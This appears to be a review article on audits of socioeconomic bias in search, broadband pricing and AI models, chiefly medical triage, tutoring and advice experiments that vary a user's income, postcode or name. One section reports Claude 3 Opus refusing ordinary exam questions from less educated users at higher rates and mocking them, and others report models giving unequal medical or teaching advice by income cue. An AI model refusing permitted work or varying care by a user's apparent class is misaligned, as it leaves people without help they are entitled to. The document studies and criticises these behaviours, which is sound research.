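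Giulietti and colleagues emailed the offices again six weeks later, adding "Real Estate Agent" to the signature, to test whether they were reacting to class instead of race. If the offices had ignored Black senders because they assumed those senders were poor, a middle-class job should have changed the gap, but it stayed at 3.7 points. The researchers point out that this doesn't rule out class, because recipients may not have noticed the signature, or it may have changed their view of Black and white senders equally. More direct evidence is that the gap was smaller where the recipient's surname suggested a Black official, which would be surprising if officials of every race were avoiding people they took to be poor.

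The Toronto researchers acknowledged that their script could not separate low income from the stigma of social assistance. A low-paid worker who received no benefits might have fared better.

### Search results and broadband offers by location

Some online services respond to a user's location without a person reading the request. In *Location, Location, Location*, Kliman-Silver, Hannak and colleagues (2015) sent 240 search terms to Google from 59 apparent locations by giving its mobile site false GPS coordinates. The locations were in 22 American states, 22 Ohio counties, and 15 voting districts about a mile apart in one Ohio county. The terms included politicians' names, controversial topics, and local needs such as "bank" and "hospital".

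Google's results vary even for the same user in the same place, partly because the company tests different versions of its service. Kliman-Silver and colleagues therefore sent every search twice, at the same moment and from the same location. They treated the difference between the two pages of results as random variation, and counted only larger differences as an effect of location. They also ran each search from all the locations at once and sent everything to the same data centre. They waited 11 minutes between searches because Google was adjusting results based on a person's previous ten minutes of searches.

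The researchers compared pairs of pages using the Jaccard index, which is the number of results that appear on both pages divided by the number of distinct results across the two. If two pages of 15 results have 12 in common, the index is 12 ÷ 18, or about 0.67. For local terms, between 18 and 34 per cent of the results varied with location, with more variation over longer distances. For politicians and controversial topics, the differences were barely larger than the random variation.

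Some of the 15 voting districts got similar results to one another. Kliman-Silver and colleagues checked whether any of 25 district characteristics, including income, poverty and education, explained this, and none did. They conclude that Google does not appear to use such characteristics. With so few districts, they could have missed a weak link with income. They also measured only whether the results differed, so they could not tell whether poor districts got less useful ones.

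Broadband is easier to grade, because a faster connection is better than a slower one at the same price. The Markup's *How We Uncovered Disparities in Internet Deals* (2022) describes how four American internet providers charged the same price for very different speeds. AT&T's basic plan cost $55 a month whether the speed was 0.768 or 300 megabits per second (Mbps). The journalists took a random 10 per cent of the addresses in every census block group, the same small areas that street auditors use, and entered them into the providers' online tools for checking available plans. They collected about 1.15 million offers in 45 cities. They recorded the advertised speeds and did not test them.

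Within each city, The Markup compared the quarter of addresses in the lowest-income areas with the quarter in the highest-income areas. In Oklahoma City, AT&T offered speeds below 25 Mbps to 53 per cent of the poorer group and 7 per cent of the richer group. Poorer areas fared worse by at least five percentage points in 92 per cent of the 38 cities where speeds varied enough to compare.

The Markup chose the five-point threshold to allow for random variation. Its journalists avoided the usual significance tests because those tests assume that each offer is independent, and neighbouring homes tend to get similar offers. The threshold is simple, but it does not account for how many separate neighbourhoods a percentage is based on.

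The providers attribute the differences to business conditions. The Markup therefore adjusted for population density, the number of competitors and the share of households that already had broadband. Gaps of at least five points remained in 26 of the 38 cities. Adjusting for the share of households with broadband may remove too much, because a low share can be a result of slow, expensive offers as well as a reason for them. This factor changed the income gap most in nearly half of the comparisons.

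One provider told Marketplace that the method was "deeply flawed" and denied discriminating (*Some formerly redlined neighborhoods get the worst deal on internet*). According to The Markup's *See the Neighborhoods Internet Providers Excluded from Fast Internet* (2023), the companies denied giving disadvantaged areas worse deals on purpose but did not dispute that they charged the same price for different speeds. These two positions are compatible because the audit established who received the slow offers, and a company that never looked at income could have produced the same pattern by upgrading its cables where it expected more customers.

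Comparing addresses within a city also leaves out places where nearly everybody gets the same service. The Markup excluded Verizon's offers in Baltimore from its income comparison because 99 per cent of them were slow, and those in New York because 99 per cent were fast. Verizon offered far worse service in Baltimore than in New York, but there was little room for a gap between rich and poor areas within either city.

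## Experiments that change only the user's stated income or postcode

Researchers can send a model the same message hundreds of times, with no memory carried over between messages, and change only one sentence about the sender. These experiments are the most direct evidence on whether AI models treat richer and poorer people differently. They cover medical triage (deciding how urgently a patient needs care), diagnostic tests, maths and science lessons, job advice and financial advice. Income cues often changed the answers, but which group was treated better differed between experiments.

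### Emergency referrals for rich and poor zip codes

For the headache experiment, Wong put each of the 12 zip codes in a separate sentence beginning "My zip code is". Wong tested Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, reasoning that a company building a symptom checker would probably choose a cheaper model over a flagship. Gemini produced 1,800 answers and the other two produced 960 each.

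Gemini was the model that recommended the emergency room more often for the poorer zip codes, and it did so in all six pairs.

| Rich area / poor area | Median household income | Emergency referrals, rich area | Emergency referrals, poor area | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper East Side / South Bronx, New York | $158,677 / $24,086 | 60.7% | 76.7% | 16.0 |
| Georgetown / Ward 7, Washington DC | $140,996 / $58,296 | 63.3% | 76.0% | 12.7 |
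| Palo Alto / East Oakland, Bay Area | $242,006 / $52,049 | 58.0% | 70.7% | 12.7 |
| West University / Kashmere, Houston | $229,267 / $39,211 | 58.0% | 68.0% | 10.0 |
| Rittenhouse / Fairhill, Philadelphia | $99,644 / $31,034 | 72.0% | 82.0% | 10.0 |
| Gold Coast / West Garfield Park, Chicago | $125,675 / $34,030 | 70.0% | 77.3% | 7.3 |

Overall, Gemini recommended the emergency room in 75.1 per cent of answers to the poor zip codes and 63.7 per cent of answers to the rich ones, a gap of 11.4 points. Wong calculates that chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in seven million experiments. That calculation treats all 1,800 answers as independent evidence about rich and poor areas, although they come from only 12 zip codes. Treating the six pairs of zip codes as the sample instead gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 8 to 15 points, so the gap is still clear.

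Results for single pairs are much less reliable. With 150 answers per zip code, the Chicago gap could easily be due to chance. Chance could also explain the differences between the gaps in the table, so they can't show whether a bigger income difference produces a bigger difference in referrals.

Wong repeated the whole Gemini test at a temperature of 0.3 instead of 0.7. The gap was 11.9 points, and every pair except Philadelphia followed the pattern. Wong also considers whether Gemini was reacting to a few famous zip codes, which is unlikely because few people outside Houston, Philadelphia and Chicago would recognise the poor zip codes in those pairs. But Wong did not separate income from the racial make-up of each area. Wong also chose the zip codes by hand, so 11.4 points is not an estimate for the whole country.

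In other experiments, Gemini's advice depended strongly on where the patient seemed to be. In *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (2026), Wong sent Gemini the same symptoms in six languages, 30 times each. Gemini recommended the emergency room in 30 per cent of its answers in English and none in Hindi. The Hindi rate rose to 73 per cent when Wong added a sentence placing the patient in the United States, and the English rate fell to zero when Wong placed the patient in Mumbai. Both zip codes in a pair are American, so the country cannot explain the income gap, but a model that adjusts its advice to a country's health system could plausibly adjust it to a district as well.

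### When the patient mentions money or insurance

Wong also tried more explicit cues. In one version, the patient said "I'm uninsured." In others, the patient worked two jobs without insurance, had private insurance through a job in finance, lived in "one of the nicer postcodes in the city", or lived in public housing on the edge of town. A final version gave no such information. Each model answered each version 30 times.

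Gemini referred 23 per cent of the patients from the nicer postcode to the emergency room, compared with 73 per cent of those who were uninsured or in public housing. Claude referred 63 per cent of the privately insured patients and all of the uninsured ones. Gemini rated the danger of the symptoms between 7.8 and 8.0 out of 10 in every version, so the cue changed its referrals but had almost no effect on its danger rating.

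Wong concludes that all three models raised their emergency rate for poorer patients, but the evidence for GPT is weak. GPT's lowest rate, 87 per cent, was for the patient with two jobs and no insurance, and its highest, 100 per cent, was for the patient who was simply uninsured. Both patients are poor, and the two rates differ by four answers out of 30.

Comparing the highest and lowest of six rates also exaggerates the effect of the cue. If a model sent half of all patients to the emergency room whatever they said, the highest and lowest rates in six samples of 30 answers would still typically differ by more than 20 points. Gemini's spread of 50 points is far too large to be due to chance. So is Claude's spread of 37 points, because most of its answers were the same, which makes chance variation smaller.

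The three models had to give a reason with each recommendation, but an auditor who read only those reasons would have missed the gap. Wong searched 2,100 of Gemini's answers to messages with zip codes and found none that referred to income, cost, access to care or location. When the message stated the patient's circumstances outright, 26 per cent of the three models' answers contained a word related to cost, access or insurance, but almost all of these words were part of ordinary clinical phrasing.

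The models' stated reasons don't explain the difference, so Wong has to infer an explanation from its direction. Wong considers it most likely that the models treat poorer patients as less able to get a follow-up appointment and so send them somewhere that must see them. Whether that would justify the difference depends on what advice is suitable, which is a separate question from whether the difference exists.

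Wong then told the models to ignore occupation, insurance and address, and to judge urgency by the worst plausible cause of the symptoms. Gemini's zip-code gap fell from 11.4 to 5.8 points, although it widened in the Bay Area pair. Its spread across the explicit cues fell from 50 to 17 points, and Claude's fell from 37 to zero. The second half of the instruction may explain much of the drop, because judging these symptoms by their worst plausible cause would send almost anybody to the emergency room, and a gap disappears when every patient gets the same referral. Wong reports the gaps after the instruction but not the rates behind them, so we can't tell whether the models became fairer or more cautious.

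### Claude's flat result and the ceiling problem

Claude's answers barely changed with the zip code. Its emergency rate was 0.1 points lower for poor areas than for rich ones. Wong gives a p-value of 0.31, meaning that chance would produce a gap at least this large 31 per cent of the time. Wong concludes that the models really differ, and that Gemini infers income from a zip code while Claude does not, but the two numbers suggest another possible explanation.

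The test divides the gap by the size of gap that chance typically produces:

*z* = gap ÷ √(*r* × (1 − *r*) × 2/480)

Here *r* is the share of all answers that recommend the emergency room, and 480 is the number of answers in each group. A larger *z* gives a smaller p-value. If Claude had sent 80 per cent of patients to the emergency room, chance would typically shift the gap by 2.6 points, and a gap of 0.1 would give a p-value of about 0.97. With a gap that small, a p-value near 0.31 is possible only if chance variation was also very small, which means that nearly all 960 answers were the same. If exactly one answer differed from the rest, the gap would be 0.2 points and the p-value 0.32, which is as close as any complete set of answers comes to the published figures.

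That common answer was almost certainly the emergency room. In a companion experiment, *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (2026), Wong gave Claude and GPT the same symptoms for a 38-year-old of unstated sex, and each recommended the emergency room 30 times out of 30.

A rate of nearly 100 per cent can barely rise. The odds that Gemini would recommend the emergency room were about 1.7 times as high for the poor zip codes as for the rich ones. If Claude reacted just as strongly from a starting rate of 99.8 per cent, its rate would rise to only about 99.9 per cent, which is less than one extra referral in 480 answers. Wong's test could not have detected that difference. The abdominal complaint that Wong dropped after the pilot had the same problem, which was easier to see because every answer was identical.

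Claude's result is informative despite the ceiling, because the rate could still fall. The sentence about private insurance and a job in finance lowered it to 63 per cent, while the rich zip codes barely changed it. Claude therefore reacts much less to a wealthy zip code than to that sentence. It is unclear whether Claude reacts less than Gemini does. The paper doesn't print Claude's rate for each zip code, but Wong has released the raw answers needed to calculate it. Those rates would show how close Claude was to the ceiling.

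GPT's result has the same weakness. Its gap was 2.0 points in the same direction as Gemini's, with a p-value of 0.03, and the formula implies that about 98 per cent of its answers agreed. Wong discounts the gap because the poor zip code had the higher rate in only two of the six pairs. That check is sensible when rates are in the middle of the range, but near 100 per cent some of the other four pairs could be ties.

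A different patient would make a better test. In the companion experiment, GPT sent 25-year-old men with these symptoms to the emergency room 67 per cent of the time, which leaves room for a zip code to move the rate either way. Claude sent 97 per cent of the 25-year-old men but only 7 per cent of the 25-year-old women, so its advice on these symptoms can change. For the young women, its usual suspected diagnosis was a condition that doctors often manage outside hospital, although it can cause blindness if untreated. Before adding any zip codes, an auditor could search for a patient for whom each model's advice could go either way.

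### More scans for richer patients

*Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models on 500 invented emergency department cases. Each case had 24 versions, one with no social description and the others labelling the patient as, for example, high-income, low-income, Black or unhoused. For each version, every model answered four multiple-choice questions, on urgency, further tests, treatment and whether the patient needed a mental health assessment. This produced 432,000 answers. The study that *Nature Medicine* published in April 2025 was larger, with 1,000 cases, 32 patient backgrounds and more than 1.7 million answers, according to *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), an announcement by Mount Sinai, the researchers' institution.

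In both versions, the models recommended advanced imaging such as CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and no further tests more often for low-income ones. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, a later review of the field, reports that the imaging result remained significant after correction for the large number of comparisons, and describes the biases as consistent across all nine models. The 2024 results were less consistent, since only four models varied significantly on testing for any group. High income had the biggest effect on Qwen-2-72B, a Chinese model, whose testing score was 7.4 per cent higher for a patient labelled high-income than for the same patient without a label.

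Richer patients got more care in this experiment and poorer patients got more in Wong's, but the two experiments tested different decisions. Omar and colleagues' models chose what to do for patients already in an emergency department, while Wong's chose whether to send patients there. The assumption that poor patients have trouble paying for care or arranging it could lead a model to send them to an emergency department and then to order fewer scans. Neither experiment tests this explanation.

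The two studies agree more closely on urgency. Omar and colleagues found that the models rated unhoused patients as urgent slightly more often, by less than two points on a 100-point scale. That is far below Gemini's 11.4 points, probably in part because of the choice of cases. Wong's headache patient was a borderline case for Gemini, which makes an effect easier to find but harder to generalize to the average patient. Omar and colleagues matched their cases to the mix of complaints that emergency departments see, and many of those are so clear-cut that no label will change the answer. For the same reason, an audit that draws requests at random will tend to find small gaps, even if the model treats people very differently in close calls.

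The cases also read like a clinician's notes, with vital signs and examination findings. They therefore test for bias in how a model assesses a patient described by a clinician, not in how it answers a poor person asking about their own symptoms.

*Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* reports a similar test of ten models on stomach and bowel complaints, with 136,000 answers. The odds that a model would recommend a mental health assessment were 1.49 times as high for low-income patients as for patients without a label (confidence interval 1.21 to 1.82). A poor patient might welcome the extra attention or feel that the model had dismissed a physical illness as a mental one.

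Sumant Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, says in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* that a test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, did not show the biases found in earlier studies. His remark is about bias in general, though, and doesn't single out income.

### Simpler explanations for poorer students

In *Compounding Disadvantage*, Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026) examined whether models explain maths and science differently to richer and poorer students. They wrote 100 profiles of Indian students and 100 of American students. Each profile combined a high, middle or low income with other traits, including gender, disability, type of college, and caste or race. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 2.5-32B.

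In the first task, the model saw five worked problems of different difficulty, in shuffled order, and chose one to suit the student. In the second, it wrote an explanation of a set problem. For one set of 100 profiles, this came to 1,400 choices and 7,100 explanations. Gupta and colleagues scored the explanations with three readability formulas that estimate the American school grade needed to follow a text. One of them, the Flesch–Kincaid formula, is:

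grade = 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59

Income affected the results more widely than any other trait. It made a significant difference in both countries and in all four models. High-income students got harder material. Race and caste mostly made no significant difference after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

On problems from India's engineering entrance exam, GPT-4o-mini's explanations averaged grade 11.11 for high-income Indian students and 10.68 for low-income ones. For American students, the averages were 11.23 and 10.62. Gupta and colleagues express such gaps as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. Across the study, the income effects ranged from 0.21 to 0.81. A randomly chosen score for a high-income student would be higher than one for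 a low-income student about 56 per cent of the time at 0.21 and 72 per cent at 0.81, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. The largest effect came from the first task, when Qwen chose problems for Indian students.

The paper's most striking result, a gap of 2.55 grades, is between the most privileged combination of traits and the most marginalised one, so it can't be attributed to income alone. GPT-4o-mini's explanations differed by 1.15 grades between a rich student at one of the elite Indian Institutes of Technology and a poor student at a state college, a comparison that changes both income and college.

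These scores measure sentence and word length, so they don't show how good an explanation is. Gupta and colleagues print two of Qwen's explanations of the same circuit problem. The one for a rich student at an elite college scored 18.66, and the one for a poor, disabled student from a rural area scored 8.42. Both calculate the voltage across a capacitor by subtracting 100 volts from 200, which is wrong for alternating current (the correct figure is about 173). The first still reaches the correct final answer because its last step doesn't use that voltage. The second spends so long on basic concepts that it hits the researchers' limit of 512 tokens, or roughly 400 words, before reaching an answer. The missing answer left the poorer student worse off, but the readability scores don't reflect that or the shared mistake.

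The prompts also encouraged the model to adapt to the profile. In one version of the task, the model was told that it was teaching a student with that profile, and in another that it was the student. Real students would seldom mention a low income when asking for help, and none of the profiles included what the student already knew. The experiment is good evidence that the models use income to guess ability when they have no better information, but weaker evidence of how they would treat a student who has already shown some work.

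### Job advice for people with high- and low-status surnames

Abeliuk and colleagues used a subtler cue. Each request began with "My name is" in Spanish and one of 118 Chilean names, then asked for practical advice in one of nine areas of life. Earlier research in Chile had linked the surnames to higher or lower social status. The models were GPT-4o mini, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3.6, and GPT-4o mini alone produced about 4,000 answers. The researchers measured features such as sentence structure, emotional tone, hedges (words like "perhaps") and boosters (words like "definitely"). They also used machine judges to grade how technical and how helpful each answer was, and compared the judges' scores with human ratings on a sample.

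Across all nine areas, status made little difference, and most effects were not significant. The clearest exception was employment advice. GPT-4o mini's answers to high-status names were more positive in tone (*d* = 0.48) and had more elaborate sentence structure (0.33). The judge also rated them more helpful (0.26). Answers to low-status names contained more hedges and boosters. Abeliuk and colleagues find this mixture patronising and note that the high-status answers used more words about networks and action.

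Qwen 2.5's tone also varied with the surname, but in the opposite direction, with more positive answers for the low-status names (0.37). Qwen 3.6 showed no significant difference in tone, hedging or boosting. The requests, names and measures were the same for all three models, so the reversal must come from the models or from chance.

Some of these results may be due to chance. Testing nine areas, three models and many measures creates many chances for a false positive, and the researchers did not correct for all of them together. They call the employment pattern descriptive for this reason. The two tone effects passed a strict threshold of one in a thousand, so they are harder to dismiss than the helpfulness gap, which passed only the usual one in twenty. A follow-up that tested only job advice, with the helpfulness score as its main outcome, would give a firmer answer.

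*The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (Mahajan, 2026) contains 31,734 answers from GPT-4o giving financial advice to invented Indian customers. The customers' gender, caste, education, employment and district varied, but no profile stated an income, which limits what the dataset can show about the effect of income. GPT-4o had to estimate each person's income, savings and wealth, before and after following its advice. Its average estimates for each state had correlations of about 0.8 or more with the state's economic output per person. GPT-4o clearly associates an Indian address with a level of wealth, which it would need to do to treat people differently by neighbourhood. The correlations do not show that it gave people in poorer districts worse advice.

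### An older test with right and wrong answers

People can disagree about which answer is better when comparing readability, tone or emergency referrals. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) avoided this problem by using multiple-choice questions with known answers. It put a short biography of the user before each of 1,000 science exam questions and 817 questions about common misconceptions. The biographies varied the user's education, English proficiency and country of origin, but not income. Education is, however, part of most measures of socioeconomic status.

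All three models were significantly less accurate on the misconceptions questions for less educated users than when given no biography. On the science questions, Claude 3 Opus again did worse for less educated users, while GPT-4's small drop was not significant. Accuracy fell most for users who had little education and were not native English speakers.

Claude 3 Opus also refused to answer almost 11 per cent of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6 per cent when there was no biography. GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed no such increase. The researchers read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 44 per cent of Claude's refusals to less educated users. In one, Claude told the user that a question "seems outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". Claude had answered the same questions correctly for other people.

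This is the clearest case of worse service in any of these experiments, but the findings describe models from 2024, even though Poole-Dayan and colleagues published the paper in conference proceedings in March 2026. They acknowledge that a model wrote many of the biographies and that these may be caricatures. A user who lived in a village would be unlikely to open a science question by describing village life. The design is still worth repeating with income as the cue and current models, because an answer key shows which reply was worse.

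### Who benefits

Wong, Omar and colleagues, Gupta and colleagues, and Abeliuk and colleagues each changed an income or status cue while keeping the task the same, and each found at least one model whose answers shifted. Their agreement probably overstates how common such shifts are, because researchers are more likely to write up experiments that find an effect. But Gemini's zip-code gap and the income effects on student explanations are both too consistent for selective reporting alone to explain.

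There is no similar agreement about who gains. Gemini sent poorer patients to the emergency room more often, while other models recommended more scans for richer ones. Richer students got harder explanations, which could help or hinder them. Part of this disagreement comes from comparing different outcomes, and a single model could produce all of these results. In the Chilean experiment, however, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 2.5 favoured opposite groups on the same measure.

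Averaging those two models would have shown almost no effect, because the effect was 0.48 in one direction and 0.37 in the other. Combining several tasks can hide a gap in the same way, as can giving streets a single overall grade. An audit that looked only for harm to poorer users would also have missed the Gemini result, or counted it as good news, even though Gemini gave no urgent referral to about a third of the patients from wealthy zip codes with symptoms that needed one.

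## How the choice of income signal changes the result

Unlike a street, a request to an AI assistant has no location that places it in a neighbourhood, so a tester has to suggest the sender's income with a cue. Every available cue also suggests other things.

| Cue | How natural it is | What else it may signal |
|---|---|---|
| Stated income | Common in questions about budgets, tax or benefits, odd in a question about a headache | A wish for advice that takes money into account |
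| Job | Common in questions about careers and workplaces | Education, gender, expertise, working hours |
| Postcode | Common in questions about local services, rare elsewhere | Race, population density, distance from a hospital |
| Name | Rare in a message, but many products store it | Ethnicity, gender, age |
| Writing style | Present in every message | Education, region, ethnicity, first language, haste |
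| Earlier conversation | Present in every message after the first, and in products with memory | Interests, current problems, what the user wants from the assistant |

Job titles show how hard it is to isolate income. Abeliuk and colleagues give the example of a user who is "VP of Strategy at a consulting firm". The title conveys high status, but it also suggests the person's interests, so an assistant could reasonably use business examples in reply. A tester can reduce this problem by choosing jobs that differ in pay but are irrelevant to the request, for example by having a roofer and an airline pilot both ask about a lease.

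Names and postcodes signal race as well as income. In Chile, a name like María Quispe signals both ethnicity and class. Abeliuk and colleagues accept this because separating the two would make the test less realistic. They recommend interpreting any effect as a response to everything the name signals. Such a test can show whether María Quispe gets worse advice, but not whether her apparent income is the reason. The zip codes in Wong's headache experiment have the same problem. Models may also infer class from race, as some did in *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*.

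### Four cues for the same group

In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) used 14.8 million prompts to test whether different cues for the same group produce the same results, which would let a tester pick the most convenient cue. They varied race and gender in an American setting and did not test income.

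The researchers started with about 14,400 requests for advice on health, salaries and the law. A typical one described two days of unexplained weight loss and asked whether to see a doctor. The models had to answer yes or no, or give a salary in dollars. The correct answer never depended on the user's race or gender.

The researchers then gave each request one of four cues. The first two were notes formatted like a product's stored memory. One gave the user's name, such as Tyrone, and the other said that the user was a Black man. The third cue was a real person's earlier conversation with an AI, placed before the request. For the fourth, the researchers rewrote the request in African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect that many Black Americans speak. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

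Tonneau and colleagues compared the cues by calculating how far each one moved each answer from the answer the model gave without a cue. Suppose a model with no cue recommends salaries of $90,000 for a nurse, $120,000 for a programmer and $60,000 for a cook. With a typically Black name, it recommends $91,000, $119,000 and $60,500. The deviations are +$1,000, −$1,000 and +$500. A second cue produces its own deviations, and the correlation between the two lists measures whether both cues raise and lower the same answers. It is 1 if the patterns match perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

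| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Black and White users, same cue | 0.98 |
| Same group, different types of cue | 0.66 |
| Same group, two different lists of names | 0.99 |
| Same group, name and stated race | 0.84 |
| Same group, earlier conversation and other cues | 0.70 |
| Black users, dialect and other cues | 0.49 |

Switching from a Black name to a White name hardly changed the pattern of answers, but switching from a name to a dialect changed it a great deal. An auditor who tested only names could not have assumed that the models respond the same way to other signs of race.

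Black and White users may have received unequal answers despite a correlation of 0.98. If a typically White name had produced deviations of +$1,100, −$900 and +$600 in the example, the correlation would be exactly 1, although every salary would be $100 higher.

The correlations are also inflated because every deviation subtracts the same no-cue answer. If that answer happens to come out low, every cue will seem to have raised it. The effect is largest for names, because averaging over 50 names per group removes most of the other random variation, whereas the dialect cue had only one version of each request. This may explain part of the difference between 0.98 and 0.66.

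Tonneau and colleagues tested more directly whether the same group does better under every cue. For each cue, they divided the average outcome for Black users by the average for White users. They compared these ratios across nine combinations of three models and three kinds of advice. In eight of the nine, Black users had the higher average under at least one cue and White users had it under another, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. The results for gender also reversed in eight of the nine combinations.

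They also counted how often a single cue disagreed with the majority of cues about the direction of the gap, which happened in 32.4 per cent of cases for race and 22.6 per cent for gender. The majority isn't necessarily right, because the cues that disagreed with it most often, dialect and earlier conversations, are closer to how people reveal who they are in real use. With so many prompts, even small gaps can be statistically clear, so a reversal doesn't always involve a large difference in advice.

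### Why the cues disagree

Models can infer much more about a user from some cues than from others. When Tonneau and colleagues asked the models to guess the user's race, Llama and GPT-5.2 identified more than 99 per cent of Black users whose prompts stated their race. Llama identified 14.5 per cent from dialect, and GPT-5.2 identified 9.7 per cent. No model reached 2 per cent from earlier conversations.

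The cues also change the text in ways unrelated to race. An earlier conversation makes the prompt longer and more complex, while the AAVE versions had simpler sentences and words as measured by the Flesch–Kincaid readability score, which helped predict the answers in all nine combinations of model and task. OLMo never predicted from the dialect that a user was Black, yet it had the largest gaps between dialect and standard English of any model, so its answers must have changed because of the wording itself.

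Both explanations apply to income. A stated salary is a stronger signal than a postcode, and a job title carries information that a salary doesn't. The closest evidence on income is Wong's triage experiment, in which Claude reacted far more to stated circumstances than to zip codes.

### Users who state who they are

Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, compared six cues for age, gender and race but, like Tonneau and colleagues, did not test income. Four of the cues stated the user's name or group, either in the user's message or in the system prompt, the developer's instructions that precede a conversation. The other two were conversations written by real people and conversations written by a language model. Seven models produced about 10.5 million answers.

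Weeber and colleagues found that the answers under different cues had correlations of 0.91 to 0.96. They correlated the answers themselves, not the deviations from a no-cue answer. A model will recommend a higher salary for a surgeon than for a cook whatever the cue, and such differences between questions keep the correlation high even if the cues have quite different effects. The high correlations therefore don't necessarily contradict Tonneau and colleagues.

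The results varied much more by cue when the researchers tested whether groups got different answers. They tested 24 combinations of a task with age, gender or race. They found a significant difference in 20 when the user's message stated the group, in one when the system prompt gave a name, and in nine when they used real conversations. Only two of those nine showed exactly the same differences with any other cue.

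Weeber and colleagues suggest that when a user volunteers a fact, the model treats it as a request to take that fact into account. For example, older users got salary recommendations up to $5,000 higher, but only when the prompt stated their age. The models may have assumed that older applicants had more experience. Similarly, a tester who opens every request with "I have a low income" could be measuring how the model adapts to a stated need, and so overestimate how differently it treats poorer people who never mention money.

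Stating a user's group explicitly can also hide a difference. Abeliuk and colleagues note that some auditors avoid explicit mentions of attributes such as race because they can trigger safeguards that mask how a model otherwise behaves. Auditors therefore can't assume that an explicit cue will show the largest gap.

### What an earlier conversation reveals

Weeber and colleagues found nine differences with real conversations, but they used only five conversations per group and did not control their topics. If two of the people in one group happened to be looking for work, the model might have responded to that.

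The same problem affects *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, despite its title. The researchers placed each of 8,011 real conversations between people and AI models before a set of questions, then compared the answers by the person's identity. Older people were more likely than younger ones to get answers that fit a conservative view on politically charged factual questions, such as whether climate change is making extreme weather more frequent and intense. In some subjects, the answers differed significantly between Black and White users on more than half of the questions. Many of these differences were small, and the largest average salary gap was just over $400.

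The last question was worded identically for everybody, so its wording could not have caused differences in the models' answers. The person's style appeared only in the earlier conversation, along with the subject they discussed and anything they had disclosed. The researchers acknowledge that some people may have stated their identity outright.

*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) separated a conversation's subject from the speaker's identity. It used questions from the same set with about 34,500 conversations and three other models. The subject was generally the best predictor of the advice. Llama recommended higher salaries to people who had discussed luxury travel and lower ones to people who had discussed budget travel or looking for a job.

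Google's Gemma recommended salaries that differed by $1,494 on average between two users from the same group who had discussed the same subject. The average difference was $1,678 if they had discussed different subjects, but only $1,508 if they had discussed the same subject and came from different groups. Across all the models and subjects, the groups that differed most got different answers to at most 2.5 of 50 yes-or-no questions on average.

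The models also seemed to have little information about who was speaking. Neplenbroek and colleagues asked a larger model, Kimi K2.6, to infer each person's background from a conversation. It scored 33 out of 100 on education, the attribute closest to socioeconomic status, while always guessing the most common level would have scored about 60.

An income audit can't simply remove the effect of conversation topic, because a conversation about budget travel is also evidence of what the user can afford. If poorer people talk about job searches more often, they could get lower salary recommendations even from a model that hasn't inferred their income. A tester who gives rich and poor simulated users the same earlier conversation would miss this effect. Neither of the two datasets recorded income, though both recorded education and one recorded employment status.

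### Writing style

Writing style is the most natural income signal, since every message has a style. It is also the hardest to test, because changing the style changes the words, so the two probes cannot be identical.

Even when two versions of a request are meant to ask for the same thing, the cause of a difference in the answers can be unclear. In the dialect version of the weight-loss question, "I have had" became "I done had". A native speaker of AAVE checked the rewritten requests, but "done" usually marks a completed action, so a model might take the sentence to mean that the weight loss is over. A different answer could then come from a different understanding of the symptom, from the sentence being harder to interpret, or from an assumption about the speaker. If the two versions differ only in postcode, an assumption about the speaker is the only plausible explanation of the three.

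A tester can recover some of this control by asking several people who know the dialect what each version means, and dropping the pairs they disagree on. The tester can also put the style in an earlier message and keep the final request identical, but then the content of the earlier message becomes part of the cue.

If testers have a language model write the messages of poorer users, the model is likely to exaggerate how those users write, according to *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?* (Bassignana, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected Reddit posts from communities about poverty and frugality, and from communities about pastimes such as golf and sailing. The two sets of real posts differed only slightly, with average Flesch–Kincaid grades of 7.04 and 7.18.

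Four models continued each post from its first 25 words. Without further instructions, they used words of about the same length for lower-status and higher-status writers. When the prompt stated the writer's socioeconomic status, all four exaggerated the difference, using shorter words than the real lower-status writers and longer words than the real higher-status ones. An audit that used such text would measure how an assistant responds to a caricature, so it is better to use real messages, edited to ask for the same thing.

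### What ChatGPT associates with neighbourhoods

A postcode can affect an answer only if the model associates something with the place. Kerche, Zook and Graham found many such associations in OpenAI's GPT-4o mini in *The silicon gaze*. Between March and May 2025 they sent it 20.3 million questions, each comparing two places, such as which of two New York neighbourhoods had better pizza. The places included 51 neighbourhoods in London, 73 in New York and 38 in Rio de Janeiro.

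The model had to name one of the two places. The researchers asked every question twice, reversing the order of the places, because the model sometimes favoured whichever came first. A place gained a point if the model chose it both times and lost a point if the model chose it neither time. Neighbourhoods with more white or affluent residents ranked higher when the question was where people are more beautiful. The rankings for where people are "more ignorant" or "smellier" followed the same pattern.

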